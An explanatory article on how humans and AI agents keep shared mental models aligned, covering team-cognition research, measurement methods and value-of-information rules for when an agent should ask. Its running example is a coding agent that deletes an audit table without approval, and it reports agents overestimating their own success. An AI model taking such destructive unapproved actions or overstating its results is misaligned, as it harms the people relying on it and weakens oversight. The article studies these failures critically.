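# How humans and AI agents keep shared mental models aligned during joint work

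## What a shared mental model is and why joint work needs one

Partners have a shared mental model when their understandings of a job, and of who does what in it, are compatible enough for each to predict the other's actions and coordinate with them. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions with tools towards a goal someone has given it, and a coding agent does this with software. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up" a customer database, meaning that it should merge the duplicate records and put the dates into one format. The agent instead deletes every table that no program has read for ninety days, including one that the finance department opens once a year for its audit. The request was ordinary, and every command runs without an error. The result is a coordination failure, a loss that occurs because the partners' actions did not fit together, even though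 each was competent at its own part.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves. People use mental models to describe, explain and predict the world around them, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a review by Andrews and colleagues (2022). These models leave out a great deal. The review cites Donald Norman's observation that people press a calculator's clear key many more times than the machine requires. Their model of the calculator is wrong, but following it always clears the calculator.

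Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, extended the idea from individuals to teams. Cannon-Bowers and Salas had watched expert teams coordinate without needing to talk, and proposed that common knowledge let each member anticipate what the others would need and do. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, list the four kinds of knowledge involved: the equipment, the task with its procedures and constraints, the team members with their strengths and weaknesses, and the way the members interact. Most later work groups these into a task model, which covers what the job is and how to do it, and a team model, which covers who does what, who knows what and who may decide what.

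In the database case, the developer and the agent had different task models, because the developer used "clean up" to mean repair and the agent took it to mean removal. Their team models also differed, since the developer assumed that an agent would ask before deleting anything, while the agent acted as though the request had already given permission. Correcting either mismatch would have saved the audit table.

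### How much the partners need to share

Theorists of team cognition differ over what "shared" means, as Poole notes in *Team Cognition, Communication, and Sharing*. Specialists on a team could not all know the same things and would not want to. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas use the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope lacks some crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it to the officer at the right moment. The two must share knowledge of what each needs from the other and when. Stout and colleagues acknowledged that this was intuition, and that only experiments could settle which parts of a model a team has to share.

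So the models must be compatible but need not be identical. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that partners may hold different interpretations and even disagree, provided they understand their differences well enough to coordinate. The developer doesn't need to know the order in which the agent runs its queries, and the agent doesn't need a theory of accounting. But both need to know that deletion is irreversible and requires approval, and at least one of them needs to know whom to ask about a table that looks unused.

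Mental models can also be compatible without being accurate. If the developer had also wrongly believed that nobody used the audit table, the two would have agreed to delete it.

### Situation awareness and common ground

Situation awareness is one of two neighbouring ideas that are easy to confuse with shared mental models. The engineer Mica Endsley set it out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) as a basis for decisions in settings that keep changing. She divides it into three levels: perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation, comprehension is understanding what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what they will do in the near future. In the database case, an agent might perceive that another process has a table open, comprehend that the process is the nightly billing run, and project that changing the table now will make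 the run fail.

Each level depends on the one below it, and the first can fail even in a team of experts. Stout and colleagues recall Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew had become preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, though nothing in that account suggests that they misunderstood how autopilots work.

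Situation awareness covers the facts of the moment, so a person has to keep renewing it, whereas Andrews and colleagues place mental models in long-term memory and describe them as changing slowly. The two still influence each other. In Endsley's account, a person's mental model directs their attention to what matters, then helps them understand it and project what will happen next. A developer and an agent with well-matched mental models can still make conflicting changes if a colleague started a data migration ten minutes ago and only one of them knows.

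The other neighbouring idea is common ground, which is what partners both know or assume, and know that they share. If the developer and the agent both know that the audit table is off limits, and neither knows that the other does, their models match, but each still has reason to stop and check.

Partners build common ground through grounding, the acts by which they check and show that something has been understood. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) illustrate this with a recorded exchange. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last words as a question, he says yes, and she answers no. They argue that he succeeded in asking his question only when her answer showed that she had understood it, whereas the usual view is that he asked it by speaking the sentence. In their account, every contribution has a presentation phase, in which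 one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence need only be good enough "for current purposes", so ordering a pizza requires less of it than reading out a bank account number.

Some replies give better evidence of understanding than others. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in: not having noticed the utterance, having noticed it, having heard it correctly, and having understood what the speaker meant. An agent that replies "Sure, I'll clean up the database" shows at most that it heard the request correctly. If it instead names the eleven tables it is about to drop, the developer can see how it interpreted the request and object. Clark and Brennan call this kind of reply a relevant next turn and count it as excellent evidence because it shows how the speaker interpreted the previous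 turn.

There is some dispute about who does the work of grounding. Clark and Brennan hold that people minimise their joint effort, so a speaker will, for instance, correct a slip at once to spare both parties extra turns. Davies (2006) tested that principle against rivals by coding the effort that speakers put into their utterances in dialogue. The data most strongly supported the principle that each speaker minimises individual effort. If Davies is right, it is normal to give an instruction as vague as "clean up the database" and leave the recipient to ask for clarification. Language models have not been good at doing this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models asked to write turns in existing dialogues produced fewer grounding acts than people did and appeared to presume common ground instead.

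### The evidence from human teams

Researchers suspected that teams depend on members' knowledge of one another before there was a theory of shared mental models. Stout and colleagues describe a 1952 study by Hemphill and Rush of B-29 bomber crews in combat training. Each man took a multiple-choice test on the duties of seven other crew members. Crews whose members scored higher also got higher ratings for effectiveness. The study did not measure whether the men's mental models matched, and a capable crew might simply do well on both the test and the ratings.

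Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, measured how closely partners' mental models matched. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly a series of missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately filled in grids comparing concepts two at a time, once for the task and once for the team. An algorithm turned the grids into networks and measured how similar the two partners' networks were. Pairs with more similar task models, and pairs with more similar team models, worked together better and performed better. In their analysis, similarity affected performance only through how the partners worked together, which the researchers call team process.

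A decade later, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 independent studies, covering 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. After correction for unreliable measurement, "team cognition", their term for shared models and related constructs, correlated at .43 with how teams behaved and at .38 with how well they performed. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The link with performance was weaker in studies that used objective scores (.31) than in those that relied on raters' judgement (.44), as one would expect if raters give credit to teams that merely look well coordinated.

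Team cognition helps predict performance even after accounting for how a team behaves and how cohesive it is. In a regression by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, behaviour and cohesion together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4 per cent. More than four fifths of the variation remained unexplained.

The breakdown by type of measure is more useful for joint work with agents. Some of the pooled studies measured how similar members' knowledge was, or how closely it matched an expert's. Others measured transactive memory, which Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) describe as members holding different knowledge and being aware of who knows what. Similar or accurate knowledge correlated with performance at .32, and transactive memory at .44. The gap was much wider for team behaviour, which correlated at .29 with similar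 or accurate knowledge and .62 with transactive memory. This is the best evidence that compatible models help a team more than identical ones.

This evidence has weaknesses. One of the pooled studies measured transactive memory by asking members three questions, on a five-point scale, about how well they knew who knew what, and members of a team that is doing well may be generous in their answers. The link between transactive memory and team behaviour was also much stronger in studies that only observed teams (.78) than in experiments (.49), so part of the link probably arises because working well together helps members get to know one another. However, transactive memory was still more strongly linked than similar knowledge to objective performance scores (.42 versus .26).

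| What the studies related to performance | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Team cognition of any kind | .38 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge | .32 |
| Knowing who knows what | .44 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge, project teams | .52 |
| Similar or accurate knowledge, action teams | .25 |

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected similar knowledge to matter most in action teams, such as combat crews, because members with similar models can anticipate each other when time is short and discussion limited (Lim and Klein, 2006). The last two rows of their figures only partly support this. Similar knowledge did predict behaviour better in action teams than in decision-making teams, but it predicted performance better in project teams, which design and build things over a longer period. Work with a coding agent looks more like a project than combat, so the result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to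 apply the theory to it. However, all of the pooled studies predate agents built on language models, so they cannot show that effects of the same size would appear with such agents.

### Is the knowledge in the heads or in the exchange?

Nancy Cooke and colleagues, who set out the theory of interactive team cognition in 2013, think that researchers who study shared mental models look for team cognition in the wrong place, because team cognition is the interaction itself. *Team Cognition as Interaction*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, contrasts the theory with the traditional view, which locates team cognition in individuals' knowledge and its distribution across the team. The interactive theory treats team cognition as an activity tied to a rich context, which researchers have to measure at the level of the team rather than by adding up what each member knows.

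The two views imply different outcomes when a stranger with exactly the same briefing replaces one partner. If coordination rests on knowledge, little should change, because the new pair's models match as well as the old pair's did. If coordination consists in the exchange itself, the new pair should struggle until they work out their own pattern of asking, telling and correcting. People who use AI agents run something close to this experiment whenever they open a new session and give it the same project files.

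The two views also lead designers to build different things. A designer who holds the knowledge view will focus on briefings, specifications and context files, which tell an agent about a project before it begins. A designer who holds the interactive view will focus on when the agent asks questions during the work, what it confirms, and how easily a person can interrupt it. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that context files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success at tasks. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge view, in which it is enough to write everything down. It is weaker evidence about coordination between partners, since an agent can complete its task as written and still have misread what the person wanted.

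Evidence from human teams suggests that both shared models and interaction matter. In the flight-simulator study, matched models helped only through the way the pairs worked together, which roughly fits the view that interaction is what matters. But the match, which was measured in individuals, predicted how the pairs would work together, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that cognition still predicted performance after controlling for behaviour. They describe the relation as reciprocal, with interaction building the models and the models then guiding interaction. For design, this means a good briefing is worth writing but will not be enough on its own, especially in long jobs where the work changes after the briefing.

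### What it means for an agent to have a model

All of these theories began with human minds, which raises the question of whether an AI agent can share a mental model. Lindley and colleagues say that an agent "understands" some part of the work in an operational sense, referring to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context. They make no claim about humanlike comprehension. They distinguish between people's mental models, machines' representations, and the observable compatibility of what people and machines do.

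With this reading, we can examine the database agent without settling any question about its inner life. We can check whether its instructions, its working memory or the project files mark the audit table as protected, and whether the agent leaves the table alone when a task gives it a reason to touch it. Both checks are necessary. An agent that deletes nothing only because it lacks permission will behave as the developer wishes only until someone widens its permissions. A rule in a file the agent has loaded may also have no effect on what it does.

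The definition also shows that much of the research is one-sided. Andrews and colleagues insist that both the people and the artificial agents in a human-AI team need a model of the team. Work on explainable AI has mostly addressed the person's model. Lindley and colleagues note that it helps the person predict the system, while the system often maintains no model of the person.

### Observable, predictable, directable

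If the match between two models is never perfect, partners need ways to notice and correct the gaps as they work. Several researchers specified what this requires of machines well before language models existed. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties that designers must build in from the start. Observability means people can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next. Directability means they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

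Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, added that joint activity depends on the partners being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions. This applies to the person too, since a developer who changes the goal halfway through without saying so becomes unpredictable to the agent. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, published the same year by Klein, Woods and colleagues, discusses a more basic requirement, the agreement to work together at all. People seldom state this agreement. They rely on subtle signals that a partner is still taking part or has stopped, so they have to guess when a machine sends no such signals. The article's challenges also include maintaining common ground, mutual predictability and directability.

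In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues built a design method called Coactive Design around interdependence, meaning the ways each partner's work relies on the other's. By 2014 the method had three requirements for joint activity, which Lindley and colleagues give as observability, predictability and directability. On this account, partners must be able to understand and influence how their contributions fit together, which an agent's skill at its own share of the work does not guarantee.

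None of this requires people to regard the agent as a colleague. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that the word "teammate" misleads users, and he prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the person stays in control. A US National Academies committee discussed this objection in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It kept the team metaphor because it draws attention to interdependence, but denied that the metaphor makes people and machines equal in authority or responsibility. The practical demands are nearly the same under both views, since the committee also judged that a human-AI team will outperform its members working alone only if, among other things, the people in it can understand and predict the system and control it in time.

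In the database case, an observable agent would have shown the developer its list of tables before deleting them. A predictable agent would have handled deletion the same way it had the last time, so the developer would have known whether to expect it to ask first. A directable agent would have stopped when told to, with the tables still recoverable. The three requirements depend on each other, because a stop button is little help to a developer who learns of the deletion long afterward.

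## Testing whether two partners' models match

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Donald Norman distinguished a system, its designer's model of it, a user's model of it, and a researcher's model of the user's model. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that a study can only produce the last of these, which researchers infer from what people report or do. People report unreliably on their own thinking, and workload, stress and fatigue change what they do. Some experimenters don't measure mental models at all. The review describes a 1999 study that treated a shared display as proof of a shared task model.

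Researchers also look for different things in mental models. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some studies evaluated one system, while others collected lay theories about a class of systems. Some looked for knowledge of how a system behaves, some for knowledge of how it works inside, and others for analogies or a picture of the system as a kind of person. Researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory.

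The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods for studying mental models into four families: interviews and open questions, thinking aloud or teaching someone how the system works, structured judgements such as prediction tests, and artefacts such as drawings or sorted cards. The families rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about how well users understand a coding agent without either being wrong.

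Researchers agree more about how to measure models in teams. According to Andrews and colleagues' review, most would measure the expectations a model produces and ignore its internal form, because the expectations are what help a team perform. This requires only a list of questions, such as "May the agent delete a table without asking?", and a way to score how closely the two partners' answers match.

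### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the developer and the agent from the database case separately answer ten yes-or-no questions about the job. They give the same answer to eight, but three of those shared answers are wrong. They disagree on the other two, and each is right on one of them.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer right | 5 | 1 |
| Developer wrong | 1 | 3 |

The developer and the agent agree on 5 + 3 = 8 questions, or 80 per cent. Each is right on 5 + 1 = 6, or 60 per cent. Neither agreement nor accuracy determines the other. With 80 per cent agreement, the pair's average accuracy could range from 10 per cent, if all eight shared answers were wrong, to 90 per cent, if all eight were right. Two partners who are each 60 per cent accurate could agree on all ten questions or on only two.

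The three errors the partners share are a bigger problem than their two disagreements, because comparing answers will reveal only the disagreements. For example, both partners believe that nobody uses the audit table, so their answers about it will match.

Some theorists define a shared model by agreement alone. Andrews and colleagues attribute this position to Jonker and colleagues (2010), for whom models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers. Agreement is enough when any convention will do, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, but not for facts about the database or the agent. If the agent's settings let it delete without asking, a developer who expects it to ask is mistaken, even if the two agree.

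Testing specialists requires further scores. Nancy Cooke and colleagues proposed several in 2000, including one for how well each member knows their own role, one for how well they know their partners' roles, and one for how much of the important knowledge at least one member holds. In the example, the last score is seven out of ten, but that knowledge helps the pair only if they can tell whose answer to believe on the two questions where they disagree.

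### Rating pairs of concepts

The most common measures in research on human teams compare networks of concepts, as the flight-simulator study did. Each partner rates how closely the terms on a list are related, and an algorithm such as Pathfinder keeps only the most important links.

For example, a developer and an agent rate how closely the terms "delete", "approval" and "audit table" are related, from 1 (closely related) to 7 (unrelated). The developer rates delete–approval 1, approval–audit table 2 and delete–audit table 5. Pathfinder removes the direct link between two terms if a chain of closer links joins them. In its usual setting, a chain is as long as its longest step, so the developer's chain through "approval" has a length of 2 and Pathfinder removes the delete–audit table link, which has a length of 5. The agent rates delete–audit table 1, delete–approval 4 and approval–audit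 table 5, so Pathfinder removes its approval–audit table link. The two networks contain three different links between them and share one, which gives a similarity of one third. To score accuracy instead of similarity, the researcher compares each network with an expert's.

A link shows that two things are related but not how. The developer connects "delete" with "approval" because deletion requires approval. The agent may connect them because it takes the request to clean up as approval. The only link they share therefore looks like agreement, even though the developer lost the table because of this misunderstanding.

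The method also depends on which terms the researcher lists. If "audit table" is not on the list, the ratings will not reveal a disagreement about the audit. Long lists are tedious to rate, since twenty terms make 190 pairs. And because people normally do the ratings before or after the work, the networks do not show what either partner knew at the moment of a decision.

### Stopping the work to ask

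Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures what an operator knows about the situation at a given moment. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The correct answers come from the simulator's record. If both partners answer, the experimenter can score their agreement as well as their accuracy.

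A wrong answer to a test question is hard to interpret. To test whether a pilot and co-pilot know the procedures, a researcher might ask them what air traffic control will tell them next. A pilot who knows the procedures perfectly can still get this wrong after missing the last radio call. Andrews and colleagues warn that many questions meant to measure shared mental models instead measure situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is currently happening. Questions can also change the mental models they are meant to measure. For example, asking people how fast a car accelerates suggests to them that acceleration matters.

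Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, adapted the method to text-based work between people. In their task, one person has a map with a route and guides a partner, whose map shows only the landmarks, to draw the same route. The system interrupted 25 pairs when the drawing was 25, 50 and 75 per cent complete, and each person spent 10 to 20 seconds describing the team's goal, the partner's intention and their own reasoning. Afterwards, the participants labelled each of their 2,987 actions with what they had been thinking.

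In the larger part of the data, participants labelled about 12 per cent of their actions in an average session as repairing a mistake or misunderstanding, but judged that their partner had misunderstood or was out of line in under 4 per cent. Some of those repairs will have corrected the participant's own mistakes. Still, the labels record only what people believed about their partners, so they are a poor substitute for checking whether the partners understood each other.

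### Predicting the partner's next move

A more direct test is to pause the work just before one partner acts and ask the other to predict the action. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. Predicting a partner's actions is close to what a shared mental model is for, but a high score can be misleading. If an agent runs the test suite after nine edits out of ten, a developer who always predicts "it will run the tests" scores 90 per cent without knowing what the agent does the tenth time.

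People can also predict correctly from a false model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git which files not to track. The user's predictions may hold for months, until the agent reads a file of passwords and sends its contents to an outside provider. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good mental model covers a system's limits and boundary conditions. A useful prediction test takes most of its questions from these areas.

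*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) proposes a harder test, in which a person and an AI agent would build a house together in Minecraft while the experimenters introduced random faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does. The experimenters would test whether the person can tell why the agent has departed from its expected behaviour, which someone who has only memorised the agent's habits should be unable to do.

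Researchers can also test the agent by having it predict the person. Chen and colleagues asked six language models to predict what the people in the map task would do next and what they were thinking. The participants' labels helped predict their behaviour, but the models had limited ability to work out the participants' reasoning on their own.

### Reading coordination off the messages

All of these methods interrupt the work or add to it, but some researchers use evidence that the work already produces. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that players' moves in a game are evidence of how they think its AI works. It also notes that Bansal and colleagues used performance to indicate the accuracy of people's mental models. This measure is convenient, but people can also perform well because the task is easy or they are lucky.

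Messages are the most plentiful material for testing whether partners' models match, and a person working with a language-model agent automatically has a complete record of them. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 110 articles and found more than 150 team measures. Those based on communication cover what members tell each other, when, and who talks to whom. Hidalgo and colleagues judged them highly informative but difficult to analyse without clear theoretical guidance. For example, a pair may exchange fewer messages because they understand each other or because they have given up trying to.

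### The puzzle benchmark

An experiment with an AI partner shows how easily those two can look alike. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) adapted a puzzle that Gergle and colleagues had used with human pairs in 2013. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes the pieces and their positions by text chat. A Worker, who cannot see the target, has to pick them from 24 pieces, many of them similar. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same pieces in new arrangements, so agreeing on names for the pieces could help.

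The researchers paired each of 40 people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. The experiment also varied situation awareness. In the shared-view condition, the Helper received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move, and in the other condition the Helper had only the Worker's messages. Each combination of role and view had ten people. The researchers counted a puzzle as solved only if the board matched the target exactly. They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to label each message as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting.

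Pairs with a shared view solved significantly more puzzles, as human pairs do. Their Workers also asked for fewer clarifications as the trials went on, whichever partner had that role. Many of the other results contradicted what the researchers had expected from studies of human pairs.

| | Expected from human pairs | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the four puzzles | Improves | No significant change |
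| Words used without a shared view | More | No significant difference |
| Clarifications and repairs without a shared view | More | Fewer |
| Names for the pieces | Partners settle on shared names | Few shared names, and fewer over time |

The third row matters most for measurement. Pairs without a shared view made more errors, yet they questioned and corrected each other less, and their messages were mostly acceptances. Someone who judged coordination by how smoothly the conversation ran would have preferred the condition with the worse results.

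Poelitz and colleagues speculate that people stopped asking GPT-4.1 questions because it did nothing with them. In one exchange in the chat logs, a person placed a piece and asked whether it was right, and the model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next piece. In another, a person told the model to rotate a piece, but in the next puzzle the model placed the same piece without rotating it, so the person had to repeat the correction.

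Humans did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 kept using descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would have shortened them. People adopted the model's identification numbers for the pieces, although these were harder to remember from one puzzle to the next. Human Helpers wrote less over time only with a shared view, which fits growing efficiency. The model wrote less only when there was no shared view. That drop narrowly reached statistical significance, and the researchers attribute it to the model's failure to check understanding.

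The experiment had no human pairs of its own and relied on earlier studies for comparison. Many of those studies were of spoken conversation, so some of the differences may come from typing. The experiment also tested only one model, GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models, prompts or interfaces could produce different patterns. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well current agents build common ground, but the benchmark can be rerun on them.

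### What can stand for the agent's model

In 2022 Andrews and colleagues wrote that an AI could not easily fill in a rating scale or take part in an interview, and that no study had yet measured both the human and the AI members of a team. Agents built on language models can now rate pairs of concepts, answer ten questions or write out a plan on request, but it is still uncertain whether their answers reflect whatever guides their actions.

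A stated plan, such as the list of eleven tables to drop, can reveal a mismatch before any damage is done. But it covers only the situations the agent included, and the agent may not follow it.

Answers to probes are easier to score, because the developer can answer the same questions. But asking can change what the agent knows. An agent asked whether anyone uses the audit table may check when it otherwise would not have. The developer can keep the original session undisturbed by copying it and questioning the copy, which is not possible with a human partner. Asking several copies the same question also shows whether the answer is stable.

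Actions are the strongest evidence of whether two partners' models match, because they are what each partner has to coordinate with. Poelitz and colleagues designed their benchmark on this principle. An AI model can repeat its partner's words without sharing a plan or a goal, but the two have to coordinate to produce a correct board. Lindley and colleagues cite work that infers mismatched mental models from a team's actions in simulated healthcare. A single action can still have several explanations, since an agent may leave the audit table alone only because it lacks permission or has never come across it.

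The best test is therefore to have a partner act in a situation where a right and a wrong model would lead to different behaviour. The developer could copy the database, give the agent full permission to delete from the copy, and ask for a clean-up. The copy should include a table that looks unused but that the project notes mark as protected. If the developer predicts in writing what the agent will do, and the agent states its plan before acting, one run tests the agent's model, the developer's model of the agent, and how far the agent's account of itself can be trusted.

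Researchers who build their own agents can avoid the problem by deciding what the agent knows, though nobody can do this as precisely with a general-purpose language model. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, varied how correct the partners' task models were and how complete their team models were. Performance improved when the person and the agent each had a model of the other. When only one had a model of the other, the effects were both good and bad.

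Computing a score may seem to avoid the problem. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated software teams of only language-model agents and gave each agent an "alignment factor" for each task, inspired by shared mental models. The factor starts at 0.3 and can rise to 1. When an agent receives a message, a language model judges how much it improved the agent's understanding and adjusts the factor. The simulation then multiplies the hours worked by the factor, so ten hours at 0.3 count as three hours of progress.

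The simulation thus assumes that better alignment speeds up work, so its results cannot show that it does. The factor also rates one agent's grasp of a task rather than comparing two partners' models, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not guarantee working code. The agents with the highest alignment also did not always get the best results. On the most complex task, agents that communicated freely reached an average factor of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for agents that weighed whether each message was worth sending, but they were less efficient because they spent 14.6 hours communicating and the others spent 7.

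## Working out whether a message is worth its cost

All partners, like the simulated software teams, have to balance better understanding against the time that messages take. A communication policy is a rule for what to tell or ask a partner, and when. The standard policy is to send a message or ask a question when the expected gain in the joint outcome outweighs the time spent sending it, reading it and waiting for a reply. The expected gain is the average gain across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

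### Asking, stating an assumption or staying silent

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to put all the dates in a customer table into one format, without saying which. The agent guesses that the day should come first. A wrong guess takes 10 minutes to fix if the developer finds it early, but 60 if other programs already rely on the new dates. The agent could ask which format to use, which would take 5 minutes of the developer's time, including the interruption. It could also state its assumption in one line and carry on working. The line takes 1 minute to read and lets the developer catch a wrong guess early 70 per cent of the time.

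If q is the probability that the guess is wrong, the expected costs in minutes are:

- silence: 60q
- stating the assumption: 1 + q × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60) = 1 + 25q
- asking: 5, assuming that the answer settles the matter

| Agent's confidence in its guess | Silence | Stating the assumption | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1.25 | 5 |

The best policy is for the agent to ask when it is less than 84 per cent sure, state its assumption when it is between 84 and about 97 per cent sure, and say nothing above that. If it could not state its assumption, it should ask whenever it was less than about 92 per cent sure. The one-line note therefore replaces the questions it would otherwise ask between 84 and about 92 per cent.

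The thresholds also depend on the stakes. If a late discovery wasted 600 minutes instead of 60, the agent should ask whenever it was less than about 98 per cent sure. An instruction such as "ask if you are under 90 per cent confident" will therefore make the agent ask needlessly on some jobs and stay silent on others when it should ask.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries in nearly the same way: the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed a gap. In the last case, the person reading the result can't tell whether the agent weighed the options and decided to say nothing or never noticed the gap.

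### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this kind of reasoning to office software. His system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. Horvitz trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

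A system can provide a service or do nothing, and the user may or may not want the service, so there are four possible outcomes. Let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, and C the harm of acting when the user does not, each compared with doing nothing. Acting is the better choice when the probability that the user wants the service exceeds C / (C + B). If an unwanted calendar window is three times as annoying as a wanted one is helpful, LookOut should open the window only when the probability that the user wants it is above 75 per cent.

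Asking the user usually does less harm than taking an unwanted action and less good than taking a wanted one. An agent that can ask therefore has two thresholds for how likely the user is to want an action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. A coding agent has already received a request, so it can seldom do nothing and usually asks even when the likelihood is below the lower threshold.

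Horvitz let the costs vary with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. LookOut also waited before offering help, and waited longer for longer messages, because users wanted to finish reading first. When it could not work out which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing the day. The coding agent could similarly convert a copy of the table and leave the original alone.

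### What a question is worth

Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much learning something first can be expected to improve a decision, averaged over the possible answers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and to Ronald Howard in 1966. In the date example, at 80 per cent confidence, an answer saves an expected 12 minutes compared with saying nothing. Asking uses up 5 minutes, so the net gain is 7 minutes. Compared with stating the assumption, an answer saves only 6 minutes, which leaves a net gain of 1 minute.

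A question can also be worth nothing even when its answer removes a lot of uncertainty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives agents planning problems in which only a person knows certain facts. For each fact, a solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent never learned it. In some control cases, the hidden facts don't change the best plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about them.

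Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the calculation into a procedure for language-model agents:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want.
2. It works out the expected value of the best action it could take now.
3. For each candidate question, it simulates the possible answers, revises its probabilities after each one and works out the best action again.
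4. It asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting the cost. If no question has a positive net gain, it acts.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, although they had tuned the competing methods for each condition and had not tuned their own.

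On a mixture of animal-guessing and disease-diagnosis tasks, the procedure scored 5.01 and the best rival scored 3.65 when each question cost 0.05 points. When a question cost 0.20 points, the procedure scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by never asking. With accurate estimates, the procedure would do at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

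*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. The agent therefore compares what it would learn from the user's answer to a question with what it would learn from a correction. When simulated users could easily correct a mistake, asking first often had no benefit. In a household planning task where users could not correct the agent, the method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of their preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage points. The users were language models, so the comparison does not show how real people would have reacted to the questions.

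### When the agent is surer than it should be

All of these calculations start from the agent's own probabilities. Asking about the date format takes 5 minutes, whereas a wrong guess can waste 60. An agent that claims 99 per cent confidence but is right 80 per cent of the time will stay silent and lose an expected 12 minutes instead of spending 5 on a question. Underconfidence wastes less time, since an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time but claims 80 per cent will ask, spending 5 minutes to avoid an expected loss of 0.6.

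Language-model agents tend to make the more harmful error. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared the results of software tasks with agents' estimates of their own success, made after they finished the work.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

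Prompting the agents to review the work adversarially lowered the share of failures that they rated at least 70 per cent likely to be successes, from 72 to 45 per cent. But these estimates concern whether the work succeeded, and an agent can be rightly sure that its code runs without knowing which date format the developer wants.

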